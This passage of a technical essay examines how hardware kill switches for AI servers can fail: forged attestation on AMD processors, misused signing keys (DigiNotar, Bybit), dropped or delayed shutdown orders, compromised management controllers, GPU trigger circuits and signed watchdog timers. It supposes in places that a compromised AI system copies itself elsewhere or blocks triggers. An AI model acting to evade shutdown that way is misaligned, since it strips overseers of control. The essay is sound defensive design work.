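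The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the storage chip that holds the firmware. The researchers rewrote the chip through the motherboard's remote-management processor. Because that processor is part of the software stack, designers of a kill switch have to assume an attacker has these abilities.

Suppose the Secure Processor's firmware has a bug that lets the operating system disable the shutdown receiver, and AMD releases a fix. The authority asks server 12 for a report and gets one with a valid signature, the right nonce and the new version number. It marks the server as safe, even though the server is still running the old firmware. Later updates won't solve this, because the keys for every future version come from the same seed.

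AMD disclosed a flaw in how its processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. The flaw could let a local administrator load malicious microcode. AMD issued an update and told customers they could confirm the fix through the attestation report. An attacker who had extracted the root seed could forge that report too.

Each processor has its own seed, so an attacker has to extract them one at a time. If the authority checks only that a report comes from some genuine AMD processor, one seed from any spare Milan machine may be enough. But if the authority has recorded which processor is in which server, the attacker needs the seed of that particular processor.

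In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD describes the first step of the attack as a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says the attack is not possible on firmware from that release onwards. This is true of a server running the newer firmware, but the attacker decides which firmware to install. Shen and Qin report that AMD saw no need to act on the seed extraction because it depended on the earlier flaw. That is a weak answer, since AMD introduced version-dependent keys to contain an attacker who already controls old firmware.

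The startup code is permanent, so an update can't remove the original flaw from Milan processors. AMD's next two generations also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops the first step of the attack on those processors. Shen and Qin found the seed's built-in error checks switched off. They propose that designers enforce those checks, block writes to the seed and remove the option of a custom public key. Until an authority replaces its Milan servers, it is safer not to rely on their version reports alone. The authority can also protect the firmware storage from changes, as AMD recommends for a related line of workstation processors, but only protection outside the software stack can stop this attacker.

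### Late messages and false checks

An attack on freshness differs from these thefts because it uses a signature that somebody made willingly. In April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana network. Drift required two of its five signers to approve important changes. A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly, but BlockSec (2026) found that the attackers used durable nonces, a feature that keeps an approval valid indefinitely. The attackers persuaded two signers to approve malicious transactions in advance, then submitted those transactions when ready.

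A durable nonce prevents an approval from being used twice, but it does not prevent a late first use. In a shutdown order, the expiry time prevents late use. Late use is more dangerous when the message favours the attacker. For example, if the authority signs permission for server 12 to restart and then changes its mind, an attacker who has kept the permission can still use it unless it has expired or the authority can cancel it.

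Where the check runs matters for receipts as well as for orders. An attacker who has also taken over the authority's computers, which check the receipts, can make them display "signature valid" beside any data without forging a signature. A regulator is better protected if it checks receipts on its own computer with its own copy of the server's public key.

### Genuine keys used by intruders

The remaining premise, that the hardware signs only what it should, is the hardest to guarantee. An HSM can keep its key secret and still sign a harmful message if an intruder controls a computer that is authorized to request signatures.

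This happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It kept its private keys in a networked HSM in a physically secured room. In 2011, an intruder used those keys to issue fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains. Attackers then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

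*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) reconstructs the break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder reached the network that held the certificate servers on July 1, 2011, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10. By then, or soon after, the intruder controlled all eight servers. To issue a certificate, a server needed an active private key in the HSM, and staff activated the keys with smartcards. For most keys, the company had no record of when staff had activated them. But the logs showed that some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. An intruder who controlled those servers could use the active keys to sign certificates without stealing a key or deceiving an employee.

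DigiNotar also could not tell how much the intruder had signed. Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates, but they could not be sure the list was complete because the logs were on the compromised servers and somebody had tampered with them. The servers may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as legitimate ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, and the industry's rules required DigiNotar to revoke them all.

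An HSM that countersigns shutdown orders automatically could be misused in the same way. Its owner can limit this by requiring a person to activate the key for each order and by recording every signed order in a log that the connected server cannot change. Without the log, a single suspicious order could force the authority to replace the countersigning key on every machine.

### Signers who approve the wrong message

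Human approval of each signature is a useful safeguard only if the approver can see what the hardware is about to sign. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three people to approve transfers from one of its main wallets. On February 21, 2025, thieves emptied that wallet of about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

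*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered the website the signers used to manage the wallet. The page displayed a routine transfer but sent a different message for signing, one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. It restored the original details after each signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The site worked normally for everyone except Bybit. Three signers gave little more protection than one because they all relied on the same page.

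The private keys were on hardware wallets, small devices that keep keys away from the computer. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis said that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. But even a careful signer could have missed the change. Rivas and colleagues found that the genuine and false messages looked similar because much of their content was unreadable code. The most important difference was that the false message had an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0, but Bybit had legitimately used type 1 a few weeks earlier.

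Thieves have continued to target the systems around the keys. Bitget, another exchange, lost $387 million in September 2026. *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports its chief executive's statement that the attackers made fraudulent withdrawals look legitimate and did not steal private keys. The following month, CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reported an even larger theft from Binance, and quoted a lawyer who suggested that the attacker may have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

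A compromised workstation could deceive an operator at the authority in the same way. It could display "stop server 12" while sending the signing device an order for server 13. It could also name the right server but change the order number from 118 to four billion. Server 12 would stop as expected, so the operator would notice nothing. But after its next start, the server would reject order 119 and every other normal order as out of date.

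### Checking what the hardware signs

A signing device with its own screen and approval button can show the operator the real message, whatever the workstation displays. This helps only if the operator can understand the message. Otherwise, as Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains, the operator is still trusting the workstation to send the right transaction. Drift's signers had hardware wallets, but *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (Collins, 2026) argues that the wallets made no difference because nobody could realistically verify thousands of characters of code. Collins's company has proposed one of the remedies and so has an interest in the argument, though the Bybit messages support it.

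Developers of the Ethereum network have tried to make such messages readable. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for descriptions that wallets can use to turn code into labelled fields. A false description would mislead the signer even on a trustworthy screen, so the descriptions also need to be verified. The Ethereum Foundation's version therefore lets independent reviewers vouch for each description, and each wallet decides which sources to accept, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*.

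A shutdown order is much easier to display because the operator needs to see only a machine, an action, an order number and an expiry time. The machine's identity is the one difficult field because it is a hash. The signing device needs its own protected list that links each hash to a name such as "server 12". If the workstation supplies the name, the attacker can show "server 12" beside another machine's hash.

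For messages too complex to display, *ERC-8213* proposes that wallets show a digest, a single hash of everything the user is about to sign. The signer calculates the expected digest on a separate device and compares the two. The second device must get the message details from somewhere other than the compromised workstation, or it will produce the digest of the false message. The signer also has to compare the whole digest, because the first eight hexadecimal characters contain only 32 bits. An attacker who can vary part of the message, such as the nonce, could find a false order that matches those characters after about four billion attempts, which takes an ordinary computer minutes.

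Another approach is to limit what the key can sign. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet that could only transfer funds would have had no operation for giving someone else control. Similarly, an authority's HSM can accept only complete shutdown orders in one fixed format and calculate the hash itself, much as a TPM does with a restricted key. If it accepted a ready-made hash, it could not check which machine the order named. It can also store the last order number for each machine and sign only an order with the next number, which would stop the attack with order number four billion.

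Narrow rules make the system less flexible. If an emergency calls for an action the format doesn't include, someone has to change the HSM's rules first. Whoever can make that change can also weaken the rules, so the permission to change them needs as much protection as the key.

A separate system can check each order after people have approved it. At Bybit, the signatures alone were enough to move the money, and the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a service with predefined policies might have stopped the theft. Bybit did have an AI system that inspected suspicious withdrawals, but Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle when an attacker makes a transaction look normal. Explicit rules apply even when an order looks normal. For example, the HSM could refuse to countersign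 orders for more than ten machines in an hour unless a second team, using different computers, approves them.

That rule would limit the damage a deceived operator could do, but it would slow down a genuine order to stop the whole fleet. A day's delay does little harm when a bank is holding a suspicious payment, but it could give a compromised AI system time to copy itself elsewhere. The authority therefore has to decide before an emergency who can approve a large shutdown quickly, and what happens if the second team or its computers are unavailable.

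## Why a genuine shutdown order can still be blocked

Suppose the authority has approved a shutdown order, its hardware security module (HSM) has countersigned it, and nobody has stolen or misused either key. If an attacker's code discards the order before it reaches the receiver, the server keeps running. The valid signatures don't help, because the receiver can only check signatures on orders that arrive.

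A secure signature scheme, with the right public key, guarantees that

the receiver accepts order m ⇒ the authority signed m.

A kill switch also needs something close to the converse:

the authority signed m ⇒ the machine stops within T seconds.

No signature scheme can guarantee this, because an attacker can prevent the stop without forging anything.

### How an attacker blocks an order

The simplest way to block a genuine shutdown order is to discard it. Compromised code in server 12's network driver can drop every packet from the authority or, if the order is encrypted and disguised as other traffic, every packet it doesn't recognise. Resending the order doesn't help, because the code can drop every copy. It would help if the losses were random. If a network loses one packet in ten at random, the chance of losing six copies in a row is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

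Delaying the order can work as well as dropping it. Order 118 expires at 14:10, so if the attacker holds it until 14:11, the receiver will correctly reject it. The expiry time prevents late use, but it also limits how long the attacker has to hold the order. The authority can issue order 119, but the attacker can hold that too. A delay is also harder to distinguish from network congestion.

An attacker can also cut the connection by disabling the network card or by taking over a switch elsewhere in the data centre. This blocks every order, including those the attacker could not have recognised, but it also cuts the attacker off from server 12. A chatbot is of little use if its users can't reach it, but a long calculation can continue without a connection if its data is already on the disk. The attacker may also be able to block only outside traffic and keep the links to neighbouring servers.

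Finally, an order can arrive and pass every check but still fail if it relies on the operating system to shut the machine down. A short press of a PC's power button normally sends the operating system a request, which it can follow by saving files and shutting down, or ignore. Holding the button for about four seconds makes the hardware cut the power. Remote management tools for servers offer a similar choice between a graceful shutdown and a forced one. If a kill switch verifies an order in protected hardware but then requests a graceful shutdown, an attacker who controls the operating system can still block it. A safer receiver might allow a minute for saving files and then cut the power regardless.

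### What silence means

By 14:05 the authority has no receipt for order 118. Either server 12 stopped and its receipt never got through, or the attacker blocked the order.

If a server sends no receipt after a shutdown order, it is more likely to be still running, but this isn't certain. Suppose an attacker controls 100 servers in a fleet of 10,000 and blocks all orders to them and all replies from them. The other 9,900 obey an order to stop the whole fleet, but 2 percent of their receipts get lost. The authority then receives nothing from 100 compromised servers and 198 healthy ones. The chance that a silent server is still running is therefore about one in three, compared with a one in a hundred chance that any given server was compromised before the order. That is far too high for the authority to assume that a silent server has stopped, although most of them have.

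Exchanging more messages doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether an order arrived. This is the two generals' problem, in which two armies must attack together but the enemy may capture any messenger between them. If the plan depends on a last message, its sender cannot know whether it arrived. Requiring an acknowledgement makes that the last message, and its sender has the same problem. The problem is harder for a kill switch because the attacker can choose which messages to block.

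The authority needs to decide in advance what to do if a server doesn't respond, such as sending a technician to cut its power. The server also needs a rule for when it receives nothing from the authority.

### An independent path or a default stop

A designer can make a valid message mean "stop" or "keep running". The choice determines what happens when somebody blocks the message.

| Meaning of the message | A valid message arrives | Nothing arrives |
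|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | The machine stops | The machine keeps running |
| "Keep running" | The machine keeps running | The machine stops |

An attacker who cannot forge signatures but controls the path that messages take can still block a genuine one. If that message is an order to stop, blocking it keeps server 12 running, which is what this attacker wants. The designer can send the order over a path that the software stack does not control, or make server 12 stop unless it keeps receiving signed messages to continue, so that blocking them shuts it down.

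If server 12 stops by default, an attacker who wants to keep it running has to produce a valid permission, which signatures are good at preventing. The shutdown then depends on checking that a permission is authentic, which cryptography can do, rather than on delivering a stop order, which it cannot ensure. Renewal tickets work this way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the same approach for AI chips, using circuits that prevent a chip from working without a current licence.

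If machines need regularly renewed permission to run, any long outage shuts them down. Someone who floods the network or disables the authority's server can therefore stop thousands of healthy machines without holding a key. If shutdown orders instead travel over an independent path, a break in that path leaves a dangerous machine running. In both designs, the component that stops the machine must be outside the software stack, because an attacker who controls the stack can ignore a missing permission or a shutdown order.

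### Machines that stop when the signal is lost

Engineers used default stops long before computers. On a train with air brakes, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released. If the pipe bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. An emergency-stop button on a factory machine usually works the same way. The machine runs only while current flows through a closed circuit, so it stops if someone presses the button or a wire is cut. If the button had to send a current instead, a cut wire would disable it, and the staff might not find out until an emergency.

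Safety rules require this behaviour in some machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires machines with wireless controls to stop automatically when they do not receive correct control signals, including when communication is lost. The IEC's international standard for such controls (2017) covers loss of communication and lists the automatic stop separately from the emergency stop that a person commands. Similarly, the US *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it is disconnected or loses power.

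These designs mainly guard against faults such as a broken wire, which cannot imitate a working one. If the "keep running" signal never changes, an attacker on server 12 could record it and replay it forever. A kill switch that adopts the industrial principle therefore has to add a signature and a nonce to the signal.

The system also needs a safe state to enter, because switching off is not always safe. Xu and colleagues suggest giving an elevator a protected backup program that keeps it working with its network connection off if it loses contact with its server. A server that holds hospital records might need a similar reduced mode. Most AI workloads can stop without physical danger, though their owners may lose unsaved work.

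False stops become a practical problem in a large fleet. If each of 10,000 servers accidentally loses its signal once in ten years, the operator has nearly three false stops a day. Industrial safety systems often reduce these by using three channels and stopping the machine only when at least two of them signal a stop. One faulty channel then cannot stop a healthy machine or keep a dangerous one running. The channels have to be independent, because three signals sent through the same network switch will all be lost if it fails.

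### Management controllers

Many data-centre servers already contain a separate processor for remote maintenance, usually called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which appears to offer an independent path for a shutdown order. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) says BMCs operate separately from the operating system and work even when the server is shut down. Administrators can use a BMC over the network to turn the server's power off and on, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

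If the authority sends order 118 to server 12's BMC, the BMC can cut the power without involving the operating system, so an attacker who controls only the operating system cannot drop the order. This improves protection against ordinary intrusions and requires no new hardware.

But a BMC is a second computer with its own software, which can also be attacked. Lambert (2016) describes a typical BMC as a specialised chip that has its own memory and storage and runs a version of Linux. It also has user accounts, a network port and firmware that accepts updates. The NSA warns that attackers can use this highly privileged firmware to control a server and bypass traditional security tools. CISA adds that owners often overlook basic protections such as strong credentials, firmware updates and a separate management network.

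The network port may not be independent either. Xu and colleagues note that some management processors have a dedicated network connection, while others use a special interface on a shared one. On a shared connection, messages to the BMC pass through the server's network card. An attacker who controls the card's firmware could drop order 118 before it reaches the BMC.

A flaw disclosed in March 2025 let attackers take over the BMC itself. The flaw was in MegaRAC, BMC software that the company AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, states that an attacker could bypass authentication remotely through the Redfish Host Interface. Redfish is a standard for managing servers, and the host interface lets a server's operating system communicate with the BMC.

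Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *A Historic First* that an attacker could change certain headers in a web request so that the BMC treated the request as coming from its own server. The BMC then gave the attacker full administrative access without a password. It had accepted a claim about where a message came from as proof of who sent it, a mistake that signature checks are meant to prevent. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists the flaw's severity as 10, the maximum.

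On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and federal agencies had until July 16 to deal with it. Eclypsium sells products that find such flaws, so it benefits from stressing the danger, but CISA's listing supports its main point that the threat was real.

Someone who has taken over server 12's BMC can discard order 118 and report that the power is off. If another device stops the server, they can turn it back on. They can also attack healthy machines. Eclypsium warns of reboot loops that operators cannot interrupt remotely, and of voltage commands that permanently damage hardware. Signing the order doesn't help if the BMC's software checks the signature, because the attacker can change the check.

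AMI fixed this flaw, and the NVD lists versions 12.7 and 13.5 as the first unaffected releases in their series. But Eclypsium had reported other serious flaws in the same product in 2022 and 2023, so this one may not be the last. A separate management network reduces the number of people who can reach the BMC, but it doesn't remove the BMC's internal connection to the server's operating system, which the attacker in this case already controls. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD processors also went through a server's BMC.

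### Switching off the power from outside

The authority can also cut the power outside the server. Many racks have power distribution units with outlets that an administrator can turn off over the network. Code on server 12 cannot keep the server running without electricity, even if it controls the whole software stack. The unit must cut power to all of the server's power supplies, and any backup battery must be upstream of the switch, or the server will keep running. Cutting power to a whole rack also stops healthy machines, which may belong to other customers.

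A power unit with a network port and updatable firmware has the same weakness as a BMC. An attacker on server 12 who can reach the unit over the network may be able to take it over and make it ignore the shutdown order, or switch the outlet back on later. Putting these units on a network that no server can reach makes this much harder, as long as the administrators' computers don't connect the two networks.

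A better receiver could be a simple, fixed circuit with one incoming connection, one public key and one output that opens a relay when a valid order arrives. It would have no user accounts, web interface or updates. An attacker could not reprogram it over the network, but its manufacturer could not repair it either, a problem AMD had with the permanent startup code in its Milan processors. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for the one component that has to work in an emergency, because a small circuit is easier to test thoroughly than a BMC's operating system.

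The simplest independent shutdown path is a technician who opens a circuit breaker by hand. Software cannot block the breaker, but it may be able to interfere with the phone call that sends the technician there. A technician is also slower, taking minutes or hours to cut power that a relay could cut in a fraction of a second.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

A safety system can be attacked even when it is separate from the system it protects. In 2017, attackers installed malware known as Triton on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used these controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, to shut down its processes in an emergency. They were separate from the controllers that ran the plant, much as a BMC is separate from a server's main processor.

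The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers broke into the company's office network, moved into the network that operated the plant, and then reached the safety system. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on the security company FireEye's investigation, reports that they used an engineering workstation to reprogram the controllers. The Triton malware changed the controllers' firmware in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control over them.

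The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a US indictment over the attack. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal. In kill-switch terms, the operators would have lost both availability and evidence, because the shutdown system would not have shut anything down and the screen would have shown no fault.

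The attackers failed because bugs in their malware, Triton, caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. According to Automation World, the controllers shut down when the application code on their redundant processors did not match. The plant had two emergency shutdowns, according to the indictment. The investigation that followed revealed the malware.

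The default stop worked only because the malware was faulty. Better code might have kept the processors in agreement, and then no check would have failed. The shutdown decision depended on software that the attackers could rewrite, so the fail-safe design protected the plant from an error in that software but might not have protected it from a careful replacement. The FBI reports that the attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, possibly to improve their next attack.

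Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used older ones. The FBI also advises keeping safety systems on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, with engineering workstations that connect to nothing else. The controllers have a physical key switch, and the FBI recommends an alarm whenever the switch is in the position that allows reprogramming. Unlike a password, the switch can stop a remote attacker, provided that somebody turns it back after maintenance.

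The FBI also recommends one-way gateways, which let data leave the safety system but let nothing in. This suits a safety controller that makes its own decision from temperature and pressure sensors. A kill switch can send its receipts through such a gateway, but its orders have to come from outside. A second, inward gateway could carry only those orders to a receiver that accepts nothing else.

### A trigger inside the GPU

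A receiver inside the AI chip is harder to reach and is next to the circuits it has to stop. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, presents a small circuit that watches the data a GPU writes to memory. When a valid trigger appears in that data, the circuit disables or slows the GPU's computation.

1. A trusted monitor outside the machine decides to intervene and creates a 64-byte trigger with a secret key.
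2. The trigger enters the machine within the workload's input.
3. The workload processes the input, and the GPU writes the trigger to memory.
4. The circuit reads the write from the memory bus, after the data has left the GPU's cache.
5. The circuit checks the trigger's authentication code and its counter value. If both are valid, it acts.

The trigger uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common method that encrypts a message and adds a message authentication code. A GPU writes a lot of data, so the code also has to prevent ordinary data from setting off the trigger by accident. Poly1305 codes are 128 bits long, so the chance that ordinary data would contain a valid one is negligible. The counter prevents old messages from being reused.

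The point where the circuit reads the bus is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, and the circuit has no software interface that could turn it off. Even an attacker who controls the whole software stack cannot change the check or ignore its result, so compromised software cannot stop a verified shutdown order from being carried out.

The circuit is also fast and small. Forzani reports that authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. The cryptographic part occupies less than one millionth of a GPU's area, or less than 0.001 square millimetres on an 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of the largest AI processors. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a manufacturer to refuse such a circuit, although designing and testing it would cost more than the silicon.

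Forzani tested the design at register-transfer level, a detailed circuit description that engineers can simulate before manufacture. The tests used two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, which are far simpler than commercial AI chips. The circuit accepted valid triggers, rejected replayed ones and switched state correctly. These results are good evidence that the logic works, but weaker evidence that it would work on a commercial GPU, where the circuit would have to find the trigger among many memory channels operating at once. Each check takes 1,376 cycles, so the circuit cannot fully check every write and needs a quick way to pick out likely triggers. An attacker who learned how it picks them out might keep it busy with decoys.

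The monitor and the chip share a secret key, so anyone who extracts it from the chip can create valid triggers. Forzani describes the trigger as a toggle, which suggests that a second valid trigger turns the computation back on. If so, a thief with the key could undo a shutdown as well as cause one.

A toggle also makes a missing confirmation more dangerous. Suppose the monitor sends trigger 7, receives no confirmation and sends trigger 8 to be safe. If both arrive, the GPU stops and then starts again. Resending an exact copy of trigger 7 avoids this, because the counter makes the chip accept it only once. A message that means "off", rather than "change state", would avoid the problem altogether.

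### Delivery still depends on software

The larger weakness is in the second and third steps of the sequence. The trigger reaches the memory bus only if software passes the input to the GPU and the workload processes it. On server 12, the attacker can discard the input in the network driver, as before, or replace the program that would have processed it. A model working through a long task and accepting no new input will not receive a trigger. Forzani tried to make triggers harder to filter out by disguising them as ordinary text, but found that the disguise was detectable.

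Hiding the trigger in the workload makes it harder to block, because an AI service that answers the public cannot discard all the text strangers send it and still be useful. This may be enough against an attacker who wants to keep the service running normally, but it is much weaker against one who only wants to use the processor.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues expect an AI model or a hostile person to try to intercept or block a trigger sent from outside. They require the trigger's path to be in the same trust domain as the hardware that acts on it, so the path needs the same protection as the switch. Their paper concentrates on the switch and leaves the path to others. They also mention a detector on the chip, which would need no outside message. However, it would require reliable ways to recognise dangerous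 behaviour from a model's internal activity, and it would take the decision away from the authority.

Ma and Forzani's switch slows the chip instead of stopping it. They prefer this to a full shutdown because a shutdown also halts harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, they restricted parts of the memory system, such as the size and speed of a shared cache. Cutting one of these to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent. In a related thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) implements a similar restriction on the fast memory shared within each GPU core.

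For a kill switch, slowing a compromised model down is a poor substitute for stopping it, because at a fifth of its normal speed the model may still finish an hour's work in five hours. But slowing down could be useful when a chip stops receiving valid signals. If the chip ran at a fifth of its normal speed after ten minutes without one, and stopped after a day, short outages would be much less disruptive than if it stopped immediately.

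*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system that combines an independent path with a default stop. The AI model runs on one set of processor cores, and a separate set controls those cores through connections the model cannot reach. The whole system goes offline if regular messages between the controlling cores and the operators' console stop.

A chip designer could connect the trigger circuit to its own wire, which no software on the server can use. An attacker might still persuade a technician to unplug that wire. The chip would then keep running if the circuit only waits for a shutdown order, but it would stop if the circuit needs a regular signed signal.

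## Watchdog timers that only a signed message can postpone

Many computers already contain a watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down from perhaps a minute and resets the machine when the count reaches zero. Working software keeps restarting the count by writing a fixed value to a register, so the machine resets if the software hangs.

An ordinary watchdog helps against crashes but not attackers, because malicious software can write the same value to the timer as legitimate software. The conference slides for *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the IoT*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, illustrate this with a single instruction that writes the same constant every time. An attacker on server 12 could repeat that instruction in a loop and postpone the reset forever.

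Only a message signed by the authority can postpone an authenticated watchdog timer. Xu and colleagues introduced the idea in CIDER, a system developed largely at Microsoft for recovering small networked devices such as traffic lights and air-quality sensors. In CIDER, the authority is a server that manages the fleet and signs "deferral tickets". If the server stops signing tickets for a device, the device resets within a limited time, whatever its software does.

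### Three operations

The timer in CIDER has only three operations.

1. AWDT_Init(T, K) starts a countdown of T seconds and stores the authority's public key, K. Software can call it only once between resets, so an attacker cannot start the timer again with a longer time or a different key.
2. AWDT_GetNonce returns a nonce for the next renewal ticket.
3. AWDT_PutTicket submits a ticket, which consists of the nonce, a number of seconds and the authority's signature on both. If the nonce and signature are correct, the timer adds those seconds to the time remaining.

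No operation turns the timer off. On server 12, ordinary software would fetch the nonce, send it to the authority with an attestation of the installed firmware, and pass the ticket back to the timer. An attacker who controls that software can discard the ticket, but that only makes the server reset sooner.

The timer also holds no secrets. It checks signatures with a public key, so an attacker who read all of its memory still could not forge a ticket. The designer only has to stop software from changing the key, the remaining time or the code that checks signatures.

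### What runs after the reset

A reset alone would not shut Server 12 down, because the server would start again moments later, possibly with the same malicious software. CIDER therefore also controls what software runs after a reset. Its designers call this gated boot.

After a reset, protected startup code hashes the installed firmware, signs the hash together with a nonce from the authority, and sends the result back. The authority either approves the firmware or names an update, which the startup code then downloads, installs and runs instead. Secure boot and measured boot do not replace unapproved firmware in this way.

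Before it hands over control, the startup code starts the timer and locks the latches that block writes to its own storage and all access to the device's secret key. Only a reset can unlock the latches, and a reset returns control to the startup code.

Together, the timer and gated boot give the authority dominance, which is the ability to force the device to run any code the authority chooses by a deadline. Xu and colleagues describe dominance as a stronger version of attestation. If server 12 attests that it is running altered firmware, the authority learns that something is wrong, but the server keeps running. With dominance, the authority can also replace the firmware, even if the software on the server ignores the authority's commands. For a kill switch, the replacement could be a few instructions that turn off the power.

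A watchdog timer works as a kill switch only if its reset reaches every part of the machine that can run code. Xu and colleagues require other active components, such as those that can access memory on their own, to reset with the main processor. This is hard to achieve in an AI server, where graphics processors (GPUs) and network cards have their own processors and memory. If the timer reset only the main processor, a calculation already running on a GPU might continue.

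### How long a refused machine can keep running

In the simplest form of CIDER, every start involves a network exchange with the authority. To avoid that delay, the improved version lets firmware fetch a boot ticket in advance, a signed permission to start once more without contacting the authority. The startup code accepts the ticket only if it contains the nonce from the previous start and the firmware hash has not changed.

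The boot ticket makes normal restarts faster but delays a shutdown, for example when an attacker controls the software on server 12, which has a 24-hour timer and a stored boot ticket.

- On Monday at 14:00, the server submits a renewal ticket that brings the timer to 24 hours. A minute later, the authority discovers the attack and stops signing.
- On Tuesday at 14:00, the timer expires and the server resets. The startup code finds the valid boot ticket, starts the timer at 24 hours again and runs the installed firmware.
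- On Wednesday at 14:00, the timer expires again. The old boot ticket contains the wrong nonce and the authority has not issued another, so the startup code has to contact the authority before it can run the firmware.

The attacker therefore has almost 48 hours after the authority's refusal. The Tuesday reset removes malicious code that was only in memory, and the hash check catches changes to the part of the firmware it covers. But the approved firmware still contains the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker could break in again over the network or leave behind a configuration file that exploits the flaw when the firmware reads it.

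In general, the longest delay is

D = R + B,

where R is the most time the server can still get from the timer and any unused renewal tickets, and B is the starting time that a stored boot ticket allows. Without a boot ticket, B is zero. The time needed to restart and contact the authority comes on top.

Each renewal ticket adds to the time remaining, so R can grow much larger than 24 hours. A server that starts with 24 hours and immediately submits three 24-hour tickets has 96 hours on its timer. An attacker who expects to be caught has good reason to collect tickets early, while the server's attestations still look normal.

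| What server 12 has when the authority stops signing | Longest delay with 24-hour periods | Longest delay with 10-minute periods |
|---|---|---|
| A full timer | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| A full timer and a boot ticket | 48 hours | 20 minutes |
| A full timer, one unused renewal ticket and a boot ticket | 72 hours | 30 minutes |
| A full timer, three more periods already added and a boot ticket | 120 hours | 50 minutes |

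The authority can prevent this accumulation by recording the time it has granted and refusing early requests. It is safer to cap the timer itself, for example at 24 hours, regardless of how many tickets it receives. The timer could also discard a nonce after a minute, so that an attacker could not save a ticket for later.

The authority can also shorten B without shortening normal renewals. A server that has just started can request a renewal ticket straight away, so it may need only an hour on its timer at first. With 24-hour renewals, an initial timer of one hour and a maximum of 24 hours on the timer, the longest delay falls from 48 hours to 25. Xu and colleagues similarly use a shorter timer for their recovery program, which downloads updates when there is no boot ticket. They give it seconds or minutes, compared with hours or days for the normal firmware.

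### Short timers and false shutdowns

A 10-minute timer would stop a compromised server much sooner than a 24-hour one, but a short network fault would also stop healthy servers. Suppose each renewal restarts the timer at its full length, and servers request one when half their time is left. With a 24-hour timer, every server can survive a 12-hour outage. With a 10-minute timer, servers start resetting five minutes into an outage, about half have reset after seven and a half minutes, and all have reset after ten.

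A healthy server with a stored boot ticket can restart once during the outage, but loses any unsaved work. The same ticket gives an attacker extra time, and the authority cannot remove that risk without making healthy servers less resilient. A long calculation spread across hundreds of servers is especially vulnerable because one false reset may interrupt the whole calculation.

Network attacks make it harder to choose the timer's length. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that flooding attacks typically last less than 48 hours. A timer long enough to outlast such an attack could also let a compromised server with a boot ticket run for 96 hours after the authority refused it.

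Short periods increase the authority's workload too. A fleet of 10,000 servers would need about 167 signatures a second if each server renewed once a minute, but less than one a second if each renewed every four hours. If the signing service failed, a fleet with one-minute tickets would start to shut down almost immediately.

Healthy software can avoid some of the disruption because it knows when the timer will expire and can save its work or move it to another server before then. In CIDER, the authority can also issue a shorter ticket that lets a device run until a convenient time for an update. Both measures require the software to cooperate, but the timer still forces a reset if it doesn't.

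### Tests on three boards

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on the HummingBoard Edge (about $240), the Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35 without its connection board), and the Nucleo-L476RG (about $15). None of these small computers had an authenticated watchdog timer, so the researchers added one on a separate microcontroller that cost less than $3 in large quantities. They estimated that a different pair of chips could provide the timer for less than $1.

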